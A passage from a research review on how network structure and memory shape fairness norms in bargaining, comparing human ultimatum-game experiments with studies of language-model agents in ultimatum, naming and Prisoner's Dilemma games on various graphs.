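| Buyer who gained the connection | 1,188 | 1,464 | 2,300 |
| Other buyer | 1,255 | 1,418 | 2,300 |
| First seller | 1,286 | 855 | 200 |
| Second seller | 1,211 | 754 | 200 |

Earnings moved in the predicted direction for everyone, including the three people who had no part in the new connection. But the buyers got less than 60 per cent of the sum, while the theory predicted 92 per cent.

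Experience brought some splits closer to the theory. In the first four periods, the single buyer in the group of three got 56 to 63 per cent. In the last six, that share rose to 77 to 79 per cent in the sessions where the new connection should have changed nothing. A short test may therefore understate the power that comes from position, at least if agents can learn.

Charness and colleagues also found that people with only one partner got less even where the theory predicts an equal share. Everyone could see what earlier occupants of each position had earned, and the more they had earned, the less likely the next occupant was to accept a given offer. A group can therefore develop a norm about what people in each position deserve, which may keep splits unequal.

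### When insisting on an equal split backfires

In the ultimatum game, responders who refuse low offers can push offers up. But if proposers can choose their partners, they may deal with someone else instead.

Agranov and Elliott (2021), in *Commitment and (In)Efficiency*, tested this with 176 students on lines of four. The two outer deals were worth 20 each, and the deal between the two inner people was worth 15, 25 or 30. When it is worth w, the balanced outcome gives each inner person

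x = (w − x) + [20 − (w − x)]/2 = (20 + w)/3

The total is always highest if each inner person deals with an outer one. If the two inner people deal with each other, the outer ones get nothing.

| Value of inner deal | Balanced outcome (inner, outer) | Average earnings (inner, outer) | Average when both outer deals closed (inner, outer) | Groups that closed both outer deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
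| 15 | 11.7, 8.3 | 10, 10 | 10, 10 | 100 per cent |
| 25 | 15, 5 | 11.8, 4.5 | 11.2, 8.8 | 51 per cent |
| 30 | 16.7, 3.3 | 14.2, 2.4 | 12.3, 7.7 | 30 per cent |

When the inner deal was worth only 15, people split equally, although the balanced outcome favours the inner people. This fits the argument that a threat matters only if someone would carry it out, since two inner people who each already get 10 would lose by sharing 15. It also fits a norm of equal splits, so this case alone does not distinguish between the two explanations.

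When the inner deal was worth more, the outer people who made a deal got much more than the balanced outcome gives them. But many made no deal, and the average for all outer people fell below that outcome, partly because they often insisted on an equal split. With an inner deal worth 25, they refused half of the offers between 6.45 and 10, although a model of players with simple strategies predicts they would accept anything above 6.45. The inner people responded by dealing with each other more often than the model predicts. Agranov and Elliott conclude that demands for equality made the results more unequal. People still lost out this way when they could bargain freely without fixed turns, though less often.

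An AI agent trained to refuse unfair offers could have the same problem. Its refusals might raise offers in a fully connected test where every pair must deal, but if its partners have other options in deployment, it might stop getting deals.

### Telling a norm from position in the data

If a norm of fair splits weakens when the network changes, offers should fall more or less everywhere. If position is the cause, offers should depend on which side has better alternatives. Average offers can hide the difference. Suppose agents offer 0.45 in a fully connected test, and half of the offers in deployment go to agents with good alternatives:

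| Offers to agents without alternatives | Offers to agents with good alternatives | Average | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | The norm carried over |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | The norm weakened |
| 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.45 | Position matters |

When agents negotiate without a fixed proposer, the average share is even less useful, because the two shares in a deal always average one half. The developer then has to compare shares by network position.

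Both effects can occur together. One way to separate them is to fit the offers to a simple equation:

offer = a + b × (responder's best alternative − proposer's best alternative)

Here a is the offer when both sides have equally good alternatives, and b measures how much offers change with position. A weaker fairness norm should lower a, and a stronger effect of position should raise b. Each agent's alternative should be what it could earn elsewhere, which its number of partners measures only roughly. In the copying models, hubs' advantage comes from adding up earnings over many deals, so it might not show up in b.

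Equal offers among agents with equal alternatives are weak evidence of a norm, because competition can produce them too. The evidence is stronger if agents with good alternatives still offer half to partners who have none. But a change that affects everyone equally need not come from a norm. In the model in *Communication Networks in Markets* (Gallo, 2020), buyers and sellers hear about past deals through their social networks. The model predicts that everyone in the same network gets the same outcome whatever their position, and that this outcome depends on the least connected members. A change in who hears about past deals could therefore shift all offers at once.

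Another check is to compare people who dealt first with those who dealt second. In Agranov and Elliott's experiment, an inner person lost their alternative once the other inner person had made a deal and left. When an inner deal was worth 30, inner people got 14.5 on average if they dealt first and 10 if they dealt second, counting only groups that closed both outer deals. The norm and the original network were the same in both cases, so the lost alternative is the more likely explanation for the difference.

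A developer should also count the agents that made no deal. In the same groups, the outer people averaged 2.4 out of 20, including those who made no deal. Counting only those who closed a deal raises the average to 7.7, which makes the split look only moderately unequal.

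## Measure what language-model agents offer before they interact

In many evolutionary models, players start with random offers, so a population that ends near one half has moved there through selection or chance. Language-model agents, however, tend to offer a particular split even to their first partner, because they learn from text in which people describe and argue about ways of dividing money, and developers then tune them towards answers that people prefer. A developer has to measure what each model offers and refuses before the agents interact, to tell this tendency apart from a norm that emerges during a test.

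### When agreement is only a shared habit

Anagnou and Salge (2026), in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, call such a habit an "emulated regularity". The model reproduces a pattern that people once enforced among themselves, but the agents now showing it have never enforced it on each other. They propose three tests for a real norm:

- The agents' behaviour becomes more alike over time.
- The pattern disappears if agents lose the means to reward or punish each other, unless they enforced it earlier and have since internalised it.
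- Repeated runs under similar conditions can settle on different patterns.

In the ultimatum game, agents can punish each other by refusing offers. A developer can remove this punishment by making the proposer's split final, which turns the game into the dictator game. If agents that have never met still offer half in the dictator game, their offers do not depend on the threat of refusal.

A habit that agents already share can look like a norm even when they do interact. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) had groups of 24 agents meet in pairs and try to choose the same name from a list of ten. When every agent saw the list in the same order, most models agreed on a name quickly. When each agent saw the names in a different order, seven of eight models still agreed in every run, but took 1.5 to 2.6 times as long.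 Part of the speed with same-order lists therefore came from identical agents responding the same way to identical prompts.

### What models offer and refuse

Bin Tareaf also ran one-shot ultimatum games over 100 points with 12 open-weight models small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card. Each model played against itself, and all but one played 300 games. Seven models offered an average of 47% to 51% of the points, three offered 20% to 22%, and the other two offered 40% and 60%. Each model's average varied little between repeated runs, with a standard deviation of at most 5 percentage points.

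The choice of model can therefore change offers by about 0.3, nearly as much as the difference between full connection and a two-partner ring in Wedgwood's simulations. A developer who changed both the model and the graph could easily attribute the change in offers to the wrong one.

Models that made similar offers differed widely in which offers they refused. Bin Tareaf sent each model a fixed series of offers between 10 and 50 points, with 20 games at each amount. In a second version, a responder that refused received 40 points, so it gained by refusing anything lower. The table gives results for five of the models as shares of the sum.

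| Model | Mean offer | Highest offer usually refused | The same when refusing pays 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.49 | No clear limit | 0.30 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.22 | Accepts everything | Accepts everything |

The first three models all offer about half, but a newcomer making low offers would fare very differently with each of them. Another model, Qwen1.5-7B, also offered half on average but refused almost every offer in the standard game. A developer who recorded only offers would think a population of such agents was fair, even though it would close hardly any deals.

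### How the prompt changes the result

Instructions and memory also affect offers. In *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents*, Guan, He and colleagues (2025) gave agents the profiles of real World Values Survey respondents, including age, job and income. In a single round, these agents offered 41 out of 100 on average, close to the human figure. That may partly reflect the instruction to act as a particular person, which a purchasing agent would not normally have.

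In a ten-round version with 300 pairs, the mean offer fell from 40.0 in the first round to 26.9 in the last. Refusals peaked at 19 per cent in round seven, then fell to about 2 per cent. A one-round measurement would have missed the decline in offers, which happened without any agent copying another or being replaced.

Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, ran 2,700 simulations to test how much instructions can change a model's behaviour. They told each proposer and responder to be greedy, fair or selfless, and compared five ways of reasoning, some of which involved considering what the partner believed and wanted. Six models, including GPT-4o and o3-mini, each played ten games with every combination. Each pair had up to five rounds to agree on how to divide $10, so they lost no money by refusing an offer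 before the last round.

Pairs of agents instructed to be fair always reached a deal, almost always in the first round, and split the money equally. Greedy and selfless agents usually chose strategies that matched their instructions, but the resulting splits were less extreme than Yadav and colleagues expected from people with those attitudes. They suggest that tuning on human preferences may keep the models from being more extreme. The effects of the instructions mostly held up in a stricter statistical analysis that accounted for related simulations, but the effects of the reasoning methods mostly did not.

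The size of the sum may matter too. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, tested five newer commercial models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 Nano and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, in 10,000 repeated prisoner's dilemmas. They multiplied all the payoffs in a game by the same factor, which ranged from 0.01 to 1,000. This leaves the incentives unchanged, but cooperation changed substantially, and in opposite directions for different models. When no payoff was above 1, all five models cooperated more when told to be selfish than when told to be cooperative. The ultimatum game may not show the same effects, but a developer should measure offers with the sums and languages the agents will use.

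### Does the model recognise the game?

The ultimatum game appears in many textbooks and papers, so a model may recall what people usually do instead of working out what to offer. Some experiments make this recall easy. In *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026), the responder's prompt names the Ultimatum Game. The prompts in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) leave out the name but still describe a proposer, a responder and $100 that both lose if the responder refuses.

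Human-like results are weak evidence in such cases. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that most models refused more offers when prompted to feel sad or disgusted, as people do, but adds that the models may have learned this behavior from descriptions of the human experiments.

Researchers can disguise the game with a new story and new names for the actions, but models may still recognise it. Anagnou and Salge discuss a simulation of the El Farol Bar problem, another textbook game, in which shortening the bar's name to "Bar" did not change the agents' behaviour. The models could still have recognised the game from its structure.

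A better check is to change the payoffs so that the remembered answer loses points, which is why Bin Tareaf paid responders 40 points for refusing. Offers between 30 and 40 are informative because a model that has memorised the human habit of refusing less than about a third accepts them, while a model that follows the payoffs refuses them. Qwen3-32B accepted 33 and 37, giving up 7 and 3 points. Only R1-Distill, the one model in the group with special training in reasoning, set its limit correctly. It refused offers of 37 or less over 95 per cent of the time and accepted offers of 40 or more.

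A model may fail this check for reasons other than reciting textbook answers. Qwen3-8B accepted 10 points when it could have had 40. No textbook recommends that, so the model may have misunderstood the incentives. Stronger models might do better.

An agent's recognizing the game is also less of a problem when comparing graphs than when judging how fair a model is. If agents see the same prompt on both graphs, the remembered answer affects both. But it can hide a real effect of the graph, because agents that offer half from memory will do so on any graph. A developer can reduce this risk by describing the actual task, such as dividing a delivery margin, and by checking that offers change when the payoffs do.

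### The Yale tournament

Many deployed agents will haggle over a price instead of dividing a known sum. In December 2026, Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026) publicised a study of which AI models do best when they bargain with each other. The notice does not name the paper, but its details match the tournament in Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues' *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), released that April.

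The tournament used five models: DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and o3. Each played as buyer and seller against every model, including itself, which made 25 pairings. Every pairing negotiated over the same 600 products, with up to ten rounds per product. The buyer had a private maximum price and the seller a private minimum. A deal could benefit both sides for 400 of the products but not for the other 200.

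Bergemann and colleagues measured how the buyer and seller divided the gap between their price limits. If the seller would accept as little as $60, the buyer would pay up to $100, and they agree on $90, the seller gets three quarters of the gain. Neither side knows the other's limit, so neither can tell whether a price splits the gain equally. A model that reliably offers half in the ultimatum game may therefore divide gains very unequally here, even if its preference for fairness is the same.

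The model that got the largest share of the gains and the most deals made aggressive opening offers and then conceded in measured steps. Buyers that conceded quickly got the smallest share and the fewest deals. All the models had the same prompt, which recommended ambitious opening offers and gradual concessions, so they differed in how well they carried out the advice. The test was fully connected, but it ranked models under instructions to maximise profit and did not measure whether a norm formed. All five models date from 2025, so newer ones may rank differently.

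### How a deployed agent's offers can change

Deployed agents can change their offers in several ways, each of which resembles one of the update rules in the simulations.

| Route | Closest update rule | Whose deals influence the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Memory within one conversation | Respond to remembered partners | Those with its current partner |
| Notes carried between deals | Respond to remembered partners, or learn from its own rewards | Its own |
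| Shared playbook | Copy better earners | Those of everyone who contributes |
| Operator replaces prompts or models that earn less | Copy the best or a better earner | Those of every agent the operator compares |
| Retraining on logs | Learn from its own rewards, or copy better earners if the logs are pooled | Those of every agent in the logs |

Replacing prompts or models comes closest to the local copying that raises offers on rings and lattices, but only if the operator gives an agent the prompt or model of a bargaining partner that earned more. This may be uncommon, because partners often belong to different companies that do not share their prompts. If an operator ranks all its agents together, the copying is no longer local.

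**Memory and notes.** Memory could reverse the usual effect of the graph. In the ten-round games by Guan and colleagues, offers fell as pairs kept playing. If other agents behaved the same way, their offers would fall further on a sparse graph, where each pair usually meets more often. Notes could do the same if agents keep a separate record for each partner.

Anagnou and Salge describe an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which 12 agents repeatedly chose how much to give each other. The half that earned more survived each generation, and new agents read the survivors' advice and scores before writing their own strategies. Over ten generations, giving rose among agents running Claude 3.5 Sonnet but fell among those running GPT-4o, so passing on advice can make agents more or less generous, depending on the model.

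**Replacement.** Operators already revise prompts in this way, at least in competitions. Participants in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) repeatedly refined prompts for negotiating agents. Operators also have a reason to replace weak models, because buyers with weaker agents paid about 2 per cent more in simulated retail negotiations (Stanford HAI, *the art of the automated negotiation*). An operator would need many deals to detect a gap that small, so selection between models may often be noisy. Changing the model may still affect results more than rewriting the prompt, as Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) found in a small market for books.

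Bergemann and colleagues retrained two small Qwen3 models in two stages. The models first learned from example negotiations, which roughly doubled their share of the gains but led to fewer deals. They then learned by trial and error against a fixed opponent, which increased the number of deals again but reduced some of the extra share. The reward in the second stage did not distinguish between sensibly walking away and accepting a bad deal. A similar reward could teach agents in the ultimatum game to accept low offers, and proposers could then offer less.

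### Agents that never change

Agents cannot develop a norm on any graph if they keep no memory and nobody retrains them, replaces them or gives them new instructions. The graph can still change their average offer, because it determines how many deals each model takes part in.

Suppose 90 agents run Qwen3-14B and offer 0.50, while ten run R1-Distill and offer 0.20, their averages in Bin Tareaf's games. If everyone deals with everyone equally often, the mean offer is 0.47. Now suppose the R1-Distill agents are hubs with 24 partners each and the others have four. The hubs then make 240 of every 600 offers, and the mean is

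(360 × 0.50 + 240 × 0.20)/600 = 0.38

If the R1-Distill agents instead have one partner each, the mean is 0.49. Each agent behaves exactly the same way in all three cases.

For agents like these, a developer can predict the result on any graph by testing each pair of models and weighting each pair's result by how often the two will meet. The graph also determines how many deals fail. Qwen3-14B usually refuses offers of up to 0.25, so it would probably reject most offers from R1-Distill agents.

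The prediction can still fail if agents see competing offers during a negotiation, because even an agent without lasting memory can use a better offer it currently sees. Language models may use such advantages less than people do. *LLM Rationalis* compared four models with human negotiators, including in six scenarios where one side had more power. People adapted to the situation, while the models tended to open at one extreme of the possible range whatever their bargaining power. The developer should therefore also test each pair with and without a visible rival offer.

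## Put language-model agents on graphs: the experiments so far

No published experiment appears to have had language-model agents split a sum of money on different graphs. In the ultimatum games by Guan and colleagues, for example, the agents played in separate pairs. The nearest evidence comes from networks of agents that agree on a word, choose whether to cooperate, or search for a good solution. The graph sometimes changed what these agents did, but no agent had to decide whether to accept an unfair offer. Only one of these experiments compared sparse graphs with fully connected ones.

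### Agreeing on a word

In the naming game, two agents meet and each picks a word without knowing the other's choice. Both gain points if the words match and lose points otherwise. The agents earn nothing for agreement across the whole population, but a shared word can still spread from pair to pair.

In the early experiments with language models, every agent could meet every other. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, credit Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli with showing in 2025 that such populations settle on a shared word. A population could also favour one word even when its individual agents did not. Flint and colleagues later found that the strength of this collective bias depends on population size, in ways that differ between models.

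Model settings can also change how quickly agents agree, even when the network stays the same. In *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games*, De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues (2026) ran 150 fully connected agents at different sampling temperatures, which control how random a model's answers are. Higher temperatures slowed agreement among agents running Llama 3.1 8B but sped it up among agents running Phi-3 14B. At the lowest temperature, the Phi-3 agents had not agreed after 175,000 meetings.

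Passaro and colleagues put populations of 1,000 to 100,000 agents on four networks. Asking a model for every choice would have cost too much, so they used tables that Flint and colleagues had extracted from four models. For each possible memory of up to five past meetings, a table gives the probability that the model picks each of two words. The agents choose their words at random using these probabilities. Flint and colleagues had checked that this method closely reproduces simulations with live models.

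The four models are GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B. Each played with eleven pairs of words, such as "he" and "she". The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so current ones may behave differently.

One network was fully connected. With 10,000 agents, the others were:

- a random network with hubs, where agents had 8.6 partners on average and the largest hubs had up to 100
- a more even random network, with 4.8 partners on average
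- a random network on which everyone had exactly four partners.

Agents running three of the four models agreed fastest when fully connected and slowest when each had four partners. With four partners, agents running QwQ-32B took between 1.3 and 12.2 times as long as under full connection, depending on the word pair. With 16 partners they took at most 1.8 times as long, and with 256 the difference almost disappeared. Agents running Llama 3.1 did not follow this order for eight of their word pairs, and three of those eight showed the reverse order.

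The network rarely changed which word won. In 42 of the 44 combinations of model and word pair, the agents agreed in every run on every network. In 40 of those 42, the same word won most runs on every network; the other two both involved GPT-4o. With 10,000 fully connected agents, "she" always beat "he". When each agent had four partners, "he" won 71 per cent of runs with 1,000 agents, 95 per cent with 10,000 and every run with 100,000, so a small trial would have understated the reversal.

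In the two remaining combinations, both with Llama 3.1, fully connected agents never agreed on one word and kept using both. For "young" and "old", limiting each agent to four partners led to agreement in every run. For "more" and "less", it did so in only a tenth of runs with 1,000 agents and in none with larger populations.

Passaro and colleagues reshuffled all the partners before every meeting to test whether the number of partners or the lasting relationships made the difference. With reshuffling, the Llama agents again failed to agree. Lasting relationships had let neighbours settle on a word together before the rest of the population could draw them towards different words. But these relationships also tended to slow agreement where it would have happened anyway. Of the 42 combinations that always reached agreement, 31 did so faster with reshuffling and only three did so more slowly.

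These results show that a few lasting partners can change what a population of language-model agents settles on. But all three sparse networks connect agents at random, and in Wedgwood's ultimatum simulations, rings raised offers while random graphs barely did. The experiment therefore leaves out the networks most likely to protect fair splits.

### Overturning a convention

Passaro and colleagues also tested how easily a few stubborn agents could replace a word everyone else already agreed on. The stubborn agents always used the other word. The critical share is the smallest proportion of stubborn agents that converted the population in at least half the runs.

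On the network with hubs, the median critical share was 3 per cent when the stubborn agents held the best-connected positions, 16 per cent when they were placed at random, and 35 per cent when they held the least-connected positions. For the best-connected positions, the mean was 9 per cent, higher than the median because some words were much harder to replace than others.

Most of the difference between positions may come from how often the stubborn agents meet others. The best-connected agents had about 55 partners each, compared with an average of 8.6. If every link is equally active, the top 2.6 per cent of agents (the exact median) fill

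0.026 × 55/8.6 ≈ 0.17

of all places in meetings. The least-connected 35 per cent, with just over four partners each, also fill about 17 per cent, and a random 16 per cent of agents fill about 16 per cent. The critical share is therefore almost the same in all three cases if one counts meetings instead of agents. This is only a rough check, since it uses medians over many words and models, but it suggests that a developer should ask what share of deals an unusual agent takes part in.

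When stubborn agents were placed at random, the effect of the network depended on the model. These are the median critical shares, in per cent. The favoured word is the one that usually wins when every agent is connected to every other.

| Model | Replacing the favoured word: four partners | Full connection | Replacing the other word: four partners | Full connection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.2 | 16.6 | 5.1 | 10.2 |
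| Phi-4 | 12.8 | 28.8 | 10.2 | 26.2 |
| QwQ-32B | 42.2 | 43.5 | 7.0 | 23.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 30.7 | 23.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

In a fully connected test, Phi-4's conventions would appear to withstand more than twice as many stubborn agents as they can on the sparse network. For Llama 3.1's favoured words, the test would give too low a number.

In most ultimatum models, a fully connected test makes agents look less fair than they would be with a few neighbours. Here, it usually makes a convention look more secure than it would be with a few neighbours. Both errors could occur in the same system. Agents with a few regular partners might settle on fairer splits than the test suggested, but fewer stingy newcomers might be enough to overturn those splits.

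### Why memory can speed up or slow down settling

A longer memory can make 16 agents settle faster or more slowly, depending on how their network is arranged. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, found this in 432 runs of a naming game with live calls to Gemini 2.0 Flash. Agents chose among ten letters, gaining 100 points for a match and losing 50 for a mismatch. They remembered their last two, five or ten meetings.

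Every agent had three partners on all eight networks, so the experiment had no fully connected condition. Four had short paths between agents and little clustering. The other four had longer paths, and most of these networks consisted of tight groups joined by a few links. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert call the first four "decentralized" and the other four "centralized", although none of the eight had hubs.

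| Network | Memory | Meetings until the run settled | Matches at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well mixed | 2 | 419 | 99.6 per cent |
| Well mixed | 10 | 615 | 85.2 per cent |
| Tight groups | 2 | 926 | 94.2 per cent |
| Tight groups | 10 | 190 | 89.1 per cent |

A run counted as settled once the number of letters in use stayed close to its final level, even if several letters remained. Longer memory left more letters in use on both kinds of network, but it reversed which kind settled faster.

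The likely reason is that the network affects which letters an agent remembers. An agent in a tight group mostly meets the same letter, with an occasional different one from outside. If it remembers two meetings, one outsider is half its evidence and may make it switch, but if it remembers ten, the group's letter outweighs the outsider's and the group quickly settles on its own letter. On a well-mixed network, agents have no stable local majority to remember, so a longer memory mainly preserves letters that other agents have already dropped.

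Agents that linked different groups matched their partners less often than other agents on the same network, though the gap was smaller when agents had the shortest memory. Agents whose partners also dealt with each other matched more often.

If agents divided money in a similar way, each group could settle on its own split. The acceptance rate would be high even if one group divided the sum equally and another 80:20, so it could hide the difference. Han and colleagues saw a milder version of this among people, whose offers varied more from place to place when they kept the same partners. Agents that deal with both groups would probably face the most refusals.

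### Do language models copy successful neighbours?

In the evolutionary models, high offers spread on rings and lattices because players copy neighbours who earn more. If language models revise their behaviour differently, those results may not apply to them.

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert compared the agents' choices with two simple rules. Under fictitious play, an agent expects its partners to keep choosing as they have done and picks the best reply. If b is the share of remembered meetings in which a partner chose a given letter, the value of that letter is

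100b − 50(1 − b)

Under reinforcement learning, an agent instead values each letter by the average number of points it has earned with it. Suppose an agent's last five meetings went like this:

| Agent's letter | Partner's letter | Points |
|---|---|---|
| J | P | −50 |
| J | P | −50 |
| J | J | 100 |
| P | P | 100 |
| M | M | 100 |

Three of the five partners chose P, so under fictitious play P is worth 40, and J and M are each worth −20. Under reinforcement learning, P and M are each worth 100, because the agent tried each once and succeeded.

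Fictitious play fitted the agents' choices better at all three memory lengths. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert conclude that the agents form beliefs about their partners instead of repeating choices that have worked well. The result probably extends beyond Gemini, since Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini made the same choice in about 95 per cent of 240 sampled decisions.

In the ultimatum game, a proposer that follows fictitious play would make the offer that earns it the most given the thresholds it remembers, as over half of the human proposers studied by Han and colleagues came to do. But a responder that follows the same rule would accept any positive amount. Demanding responders could still raise their neighbors' offers, but the rule would not make other responders more demanding. It lacks the local copying that protects high thresholds on a ring.

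We cannot tell from the naming game whether this would happen, because the best reply to a partner who says P is to say P. An agent that copies the most common letter therefore behaves exactly like one that forms beliefs about its partner and chooses the best reply. The agents also had instructions to choose the letter most likely to succeed and could not see their partners' scores, so they had no way to copy a partner for earning more.

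Agents did see all their neighbours' past choices and payoffs in *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (He, Kuhlman and Deng, 2026). Groups of 16 gpt-oss-120b agents, each with three neighbours, searched a 101 by 101 grid for the square with the highest payoff. The agents chose a square close to a neighbour's previous one 77 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for people in an earlier version of the experiment.

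However, agents that copied more did not earn much more. The correlation between copying and earnings was 0.25, compared with 0.69 for people and about 0.9 for programs designed for this kind of search. He and colleagues take this as a sign that the agents copied positions with little regard for payoffs. The evidence is indirect, since the correlation does not show which neighbour an agent copied, but it gives no reason to think that agents copy in the way that raises offers in the ultimatum models. Operators could still impose that kind of copying by replacing agents' prompts.

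### Cooperation on fixed and changing networks

Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues repeated the large human Prisoner's Dilemma experiment with language-model agents, using the same lattice, the same uneven network and the same sequence of new neighbours for the rewired controls. They called the two actions "green" and "brown" in the prompts to make the models less likely to recognise the game. Agents saw what their neighbours had done and earned in the previous round.

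Nine open-weight models cooperated at very different rates on the lattice. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues continued with a version of Llama 4 because its average cooperation rate was closest to the human one, so its resemblance to people on the lattice is partly a result of that choice. The table shows how often agents cooperated and how much individual agents differed, with the spread among people for comparison.

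| Network | Neighbours | Agents' cooperation | Spread among agents (standard deviation) | Spread among people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lattice | Fixed | 29.1 per cent | 6.9 | 17.0 |
| Lattice | New each round | 23.8 per cent | 4.7 | 20.9 |
| Uneven | Fixed | 31.4 per cent | 14.8 | 15.8 |
| Uneven | New each round | 36.1 per cent | 8.9 | 20.9 |

Among people, average cooperation was higher with fixed neighbours on both networks. Among the agents, it was 5 percentage points higher on the lattice and 5 points lower on the uneven network, so the experiment gives little reason to expect that fixed neighbours generally make language models more cooperative. The two fixed networks gave similar results for both people and agents.

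The agents also behaved differently from people despite the similar averages. They varied less from one another than people did, especially on the lattice. Like people, they usually responded to their neighbours' cooperation, but often more strongly. On the fixed lattice, their cooperation rates after a cooperative move differed from people's by 39 percentage points on average. Replacing a fifth of the agents with ones that chose at random reduced this gap but did not close it.

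Agents matching the human average on one network is weak evidence that they will match it on another. If they reach that average by responding differently from people, changing their neighbours can move them away from it. The same would apply to agents that match people's average offer in the ultimatum game.

### Personalities, hubs and the number of partners

In *NetworkGames*, Qiu (2025) gave each of 50 agents one of the 16 Myers-Briggs personality types and had them play the Prisoner's Dilemma with their neighbours. All the agents ran Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model. In paired games, agents with "feeling" personalities cooperated 76 per cent of the time, and those with "thinking" personalities 22 per cent.

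Qiu changed the personalities of only the five best-connected agents on a network with hubs. Mutual cooperation was 44 per cent when all personalities were random. It rose to 67 per cent when the hubs had a sociable "feeling" personality and fell to 28 per cent when they had a commanding "thinking" one.

Hubs could have such an effect without influencing anyone. Five hubs with ten partners each could be in up to half of the network's 96 pairs, so their own choices make up much of the average. Agents could also see their partners' personality types, so they may have responded partly to a hub's label rather than to anything it did. To measure influence, an experimenter would have to look separately at pairs without a hub.

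Qiu also compared networks with about four partners per agent:

| Network | Clustering | Cooperation over 20 rounds | Over 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 0.09 | 48 per cent | 52 per cent |
| Small-world, few shortcuts | 0.34 | 46 per cent | 46 per cent |
| Small-world, many shortcuts | 0.14 | 37 per cent | 44 per cent |
| With hubs | 0.26 | 42 per cent | 47 per cent |

Qiu argues that tight local groups protect cooperation on the regular network and that long-range shortcuts expose these groups to exploitation. But the regular network has the least clustering of the four, which contradicts this explanation. Its low clustering and short paths suggest that it is a random graph in which every agent has the same number of partners, not a lattice. The differences in cooperation may be real, but they are not evidence that clustering helps language models cooperate.

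The information available to agents had a larger effect than most of these changes to the network. When Qiu removed the summary of how an agent's neighbours had behaved, cooperation fell from about 45 to 25 per cent. Removing the history of play with the current partner hardly changed it.

The number of partners complicates a third experiment. In *Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI*, Fardnia, Seyedin and colleagues (2026) had groups of eight agents decide each round whether to pay 5 cents per partner to give each partner 10 cents. Agents could also drop and add partners between rounds. In mixed groups of four small models, the cooperation rate was 76 per cent on a random network, 70 per cent on a network grown by favouring links to well-connected agents, and 66 per cent on a small-world network.

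Fardnia and colleagues credit the random network's structure for its cooperation, because they think it lets agents interact more broadly. But agents on that network started with the fewest partners, 2.5 on average, compared with 3.5 on another network and 6.25 on the small-world network. The small-world network had the least cooperation, and it was almost fully connected, since each of the eight agents could have at most seven partners.

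Even that does not show that having few partners makes the models more generous, because the rules alone could have produced some of the gap. Each agent started with $1 and had to defect when it could not afford to cooperate. Cooperating with six partners cost 30 cents per round, so an agent that got nothing back could do it only three times, compared with ten times with two partners. Llama 3 also went against the pattern, cooperating less on the random network than on the other two.

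### From words and cooperation to dividing a sum

Each of these games lacks something that matters in the ultimatum game:

| Game | Players' interests conflict | A player can refuse an unequal split | Experiments with full connection and sparse graphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming game | No | No | Yes |
| Searching a grid | No | No | No |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Yes | No | No |
| Paying to benefit partners | Yes | No | No |
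| Ultimatum game | Yes | Yes | No |

In the naming game, any shared word is as good as any other, and a mismatch hurts both agents equally. In the ultimatum game, agents can agree perfectly on an offer of 0.1 and an equally low acceptance threshold. A network that speeds up agreement may therefore only make responders accept low offers sooner. Experiments on words can't show whether a language model would reject 0.1 now to get better offers later.

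The Prisoner's Dilemma has a conflict of interest, but the agents studied by Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues, like the human players in earlier experiments, could not punish one neighbour without punishing the rest. Fixed neighbours could therefore promote fair splits more than they promoted cooperation, at least if the agents remember who offered what.

Fair division also differs in that many models offer half before they have interacted with any other agent. The search experiment shows how a shared starting point can hide a network's effect. Without instructions about where to begin, the agents chose the exact centre of the grid in 7,677 of 7,680 first moves, and the network had no detectable effect on their earnings. When He and colleagues added one sentence telling agents to choose their first square at random, groups with shorter paths between agents earned significantly more. That sentence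 raised average earnings by 9 points out of 100, over three times the difference between the best and worst networks.

If the agents in a bargaining test all start at an even split, there may likewise be nothing for the network to change, so an unchanged average would be weak evidence that the network does not matter.

Recent models may easily abandon an equal split when others do. Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, placed agents in two arbitrary groups and had them divide ten points between a member of each. GPT-6 Astra split the points 5:5 in 590 of 592 replies. When Chen then showed it a scripted history in which each group favoured its own members, and let it keep points for itself, it gave its own group 5.6 points more than the other. The gap was 5.0 points when the history contained only other agents' choices, and 0.2 when it contained only the model's own.

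The even splits had lasted because every agent began with one and so saw only even splits. Claude Sonnet 5.5 behaved similarly. The same kind of history affected Claude Opus 5.5 less, leaving a gap of 0.8 points.

These were gifts to two other agents, who could not refuse them as a bargaining partner could. But if models also copy what they see in bargaining, the network they learn from could matter more than the network they bargain on. If one of an agent's four neighbours on a sparse graph made low offers, the agent would see low offers in a quarter of its deals. Under full connection, that neighbour might be one of a hundred partners. A sparse network could then help low offers become common among neighbours while keeping them from spreading to the rest of the population.

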